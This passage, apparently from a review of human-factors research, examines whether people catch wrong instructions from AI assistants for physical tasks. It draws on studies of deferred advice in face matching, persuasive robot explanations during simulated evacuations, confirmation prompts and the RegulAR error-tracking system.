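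All the instructions were correct, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the questions helped people catch errors. Participants rated their trust in the instructions at 4.9 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit, and two said they had never doubted the instructions until they failed the task. The questions made people more curious, but there is no sign that people became suspicious of the instructions.

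The questions might help people reject a wrong step, because someone who knows what a step is for can notice when it doesn't serve that purpose. They might also lead people to skip a correct step that seems unnecessary, such as shaking a spray can. Researchers could test for both effects by adding the questions to an experiment like the one Rejc ran with the juice mixer, and counting the wrong steps people follow and the correct ones they reject.

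In the circuit task, the eight people who had the questions rated their understanding at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the eight who didn't. People who realise how little they understand may be more willing to check an instruction, but they may also be more willing to defer to the assistant.

### Holding advice back

People who form their own opinion before seeing a machine's advice have something to compare it with. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three online experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time.

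In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key 27% of the time. When they did, they were more likely to follow the verdict. When they didn't, they did better on pairs the AI had got wrong but worse on pairs it had got right. Overall, they were no more accurate than when they saw the verdict automatically.

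In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict on each pair of faces but could also ask for a similarity score. When they asked for the score, they followed the verdict less often and made more mistakes on pairs where it was correct. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided, but ask for supporting details when they already doubt the verdict. People who press an assistant's "why?" button might therefore often doubt the instruction already, whether or not it is wrong.

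The last experiment, with 86 people, went further. Participants gave their own answer first, and the AI's verdict appeared only if it disagreed. The reported results allow a comparison across all the pairs:

| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differed from the AI's when the AI was wrong | 72% | 62% |
| Final answer differed from the AI's when the AI was right | 6% | 4% |
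| Final answer was correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1 when the verdict was always visible and 2.0 when it wasn't, so people were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones in both conditions. The small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

When people disagreed with the AI and were then shown its wrong verdict, they rejected it about 84% of the time. But they also rejected about 41% of the correct verdicts that contradicted them. For a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider.

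That last problem would also affect a physical assistant that speaks only when the user departs from its plan. If the plan is for an ordinary cap and the user expects one too, the user will turn it without pressing and the assistant will stay silent. Also, while anyone can guess whether two faces match, someone who has never seen a tilt-turn window may have no first answer to give, and testing a guess could damage something.

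Xu and colleagues tried to prevent overreliance on AI in a different way, by splitting hard questions into smaller ones that people answered without seeing the model's conclusion. People showed no sign of overreliance, but they also lost the benefit of good advice. On questions the model got right, they were about 25 percentage points less accurate than people who saw its suggestions, and about 8 points less accurate than people who had no help.

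### Reasons that people can't check

In an on-screen simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, a robot's explanations made people follow it more but gave them no way to judge whether they should. Developers often add explanations hoping to help people judge advice better.

The robot first led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously bad route, including a figure of eight around some office cubicles. An emergency then began. A crowd of animated figures ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another, and both exits were equally far away. The researchers varied what the robot's message said:

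| Message | Participants who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

About 60 people received each message. The last two drew significantly more followers than no message did, although the no-message figure came from an earlier experiment with the same simulation. The claim about the closest exit was the most persuasive. Like the similar claim in the virtual office, it was false but hard to check in time.

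The two exits were equally good, so following the robot was not a mistake and the experiment can't measure how often people over-rely on it. It shows only that the messages increased compliance. A longer message, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

Showing people evidence they can examine for themselves may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several ways of helping people check factual claims. When an AI assistant showed only the evidence it had found, along with search results, people were right 79.3% of the time in cases the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 61.5% without help. In cases it had judged wrongly, the evidence did not make people less accurate. No other form of help in the comparison improved accuracy in the first group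 of cases without reducing it in the second. The evidence may sometimes have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

For a physical task, the equivalent would be to direct the user's attention to the object. A user told to "look for arrows or writing on the cap" can discover that the cap is child-proof. An instruction such as "Turn the cap, because that releases the seal" includes what sounds like a reason, but it doesn't give the user anything to check.

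### Previews and confirmations

The spoken preview in Ho and colleagues' assistant protects users from movements they don't want, but it can reveal a wrong instruction only if it includes the wrong part. In the pill bottle demonstration, the preview of the second attempt was "I can push fingers and turn wrist", which at least includes the push.

A weak movement could reveal more as a preview than a vague sentence, since the user would feel which hand the system was about to move. It would probably reveal less about force. If the user has never heard of the missing step, any preview will seem complete. These are predictions, because nobody has yet compared the previews.

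The closest on-screen trial is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained inserted errors. Participants generally judged the two error-free tasks more accurately, so reviewing a plan did not ensure that they noticed its errors. The study counted both the errors people accepted and the correct work they doubted. A trial of physical previews would also need to count both.

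Ibrahim and colleagues list extra clicks and disclaimers among the ways to slow people down at critical moments and reduce their reliance on AI, but people may get used to them. If one instruction in 200 is wrong and each confirmation takes five seconds, the user spends nearly 17 minutes on confirmations for every wrong instruction. If habit has reduced the chance of noticing the error to 20%, the user spends about 83 minutes for every error caught. None of these trials lasted long enough to measure how quickly the habit forms.

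An assistant should ask for confirmation mainly before steps that are dangerous or hard to undo, based on the earlier reasoning about when a check is worth the time it takes. If that is one step in ten, the user spends a tenth as much time confirming as they would if they confirmed every step, and each request is unusual enough to attract some attention. But the assistant has to know which steps are dangerous, and it may misjudge them for the same reason it gets the instruction wrong.

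### Watching the user work

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an augmented reality assistant that uses a camera to check for the user's mistakes once the movement has begun, but it treats its own instructions as correct.

RegulAR first uses a language model to turn a recipe or manual into a diagram of which steps must come before others. Every five seconds, another model examines recent pictures from the headset and estimates what the user is doing. If the user has started an action before finishing the steps it depends on, RegulAR reports a skipped step. The model can also report that an action has gone wrong, or that the user has changed the method or an ingredient or done something extra.

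RegulAR then decides how prominent to make the warning. It gives each affected action a value r between 0 and 1, which is higher if many later actions depend on it and if an error there is risky. For two affected actions, the overall impact is

impact = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

and each further action adds another factor. With values of 0.3 and 0.5, the impact is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Several small problems can therefore add up to a prominent warning, while a minor one, such as stirring eggs with a spoon instead of a fork, gets only a gentle suggestion.

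Twelve people each did two tasks, making scrambled eggs in a microwave and making a scented candle, using RegulAR for one and a similar assistant without the graph for the other. The researchers left out some materials and supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper. Participants rated RegulAR's help in recognising errors at 6.1 out of 7 and the other assistant's at 4.0. The researchers did not measure whether people recovered from mistakes faster or more often, so the evidence that users benefited comes mainly from their ratings.

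The researchers did measure how well the assistants recognised users' errors. These counts follow from the rates they report:

| What the user did | RegulAR: errors recognised | RegulAR: false detections | Without the graph: errors recognised | Without the graph: false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step | 16 of 21 | 5 | 12 of 18 | 45 |
| Carried out an action wrongly | 5 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
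| Changed the method or an ingredient | 47 of 59 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 |
| Did something extra | 20 of 22 | 10 | 16 of 16 | 17 |

The graph clearly improved the assistant's judgement, mainly by preventing false reports of skipped steps. Still, 26 of RegulAR's 114 detections (23%) were false, and it missed 21 of 109 errors. Its real performance was somewhat worse, because these counts exclude the roughly 10% of the time when the assistant misidentified what the user was doing.

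A tracker's mistakes can lead to wrong instructions. The assistant without the graph lost track of one participant's progress and kept suggesting the participant add milk, which was already in the bowl. This left the egg mixture over-diluted. Users may also assume they did a step correctly if the tracker misses an error, or undo correct work if it reports an error that isn't there.

RegulAR displays the steps it has recorded as complete, so users could spot a tracking mistake, but Ye and colleagues did not test whether they do. Participants sometimes left decisions to the assistant when they were unsure, which is also when they would find its mistakes hardest to recognise.

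Errors in the instructions can also carry over into the graph. If a pill bottle's manual left out the step of pressing the cap, the graph would leave it out too. RegulAR would then not report a missing step when someone turned the cap without pressing it, and it might treat pressing as unnecessary. The graphs were fairly accurate. In ten that the researchers audited, about 5% of actions and 3% of the links between steps contained errors.

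Half of the participants noticed delays, and some warnings came too late to be useful. *HoloAssist* (2023), a collection of recordings in which one person guides another through a physical task, provides a human comparison. Instructors interrupted critical mistakes within five seconds and left many others for the person to correct, or corrected them later. An assistant that captures images only every five seconds, and then needs time to process them, will often be slower than these instructors were with critical mistakes.

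Stop commands have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Students wearing the motorised brace typically signalled a wrong movement only after it was over, and saying "EMS, stop" would probably take longer than squeezing a ball. Moving against the stimulation may be quicker, but Ho and colleagues' system also stops when a limb bumps into something, so it can't always distinguish a refusal from an accident. Slower movements would give people more time to object, but would also slow down every correct movement.

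### Asking for another attempt

A command such as "think again" helps users correct an error only if they have noticed it and the next attempt is better. In *Lost in Instructions*, the next attempt was seldom better for the blind participants.

The command's value also depends on how often people reject correct instructions. Suppose an assistant gives correct instructions in 80 of 100 cases, users catch 80% of the wrong ones, and a second attempt is right 60% of the time. If users reject 5% of the correct instructions, they ask for 20 new attempts and end up with 88 correct instructions. If they reject 30%, they ask for 40 new attempts and still have only 80 correct instructions. The working muscle-stimulation system takes about 24 seconds per attempt, so those 40 attempts would add about 16 minutes of waiting.

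Letting people change part of an instruction could avoid some of this waste. Microsoft's *Guideline 9* recommends making it easy to edit an AI system's output when it is only partly right, for example by changing one section of a suggested driving route. This is design advice, not a trial result, but HEAR's menus similarly let users replace one doubtful phrase and keep the rest. With a pill bottle, the user could ask to add a downward push without risking losing the grip and turn that were already correct.

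RegulAR can also direct people back to the point where a task went wrong. When one participant added cocoa powder to the eggs, RegulAR explained the problem and told them to start again from cracking the eggs, whereas the assistant without the graph reported an error but not how to fix it. This advice is useful if the tracker is right, but if it has mistaken pepper for cocoa powder, the user will throw away good eggs.
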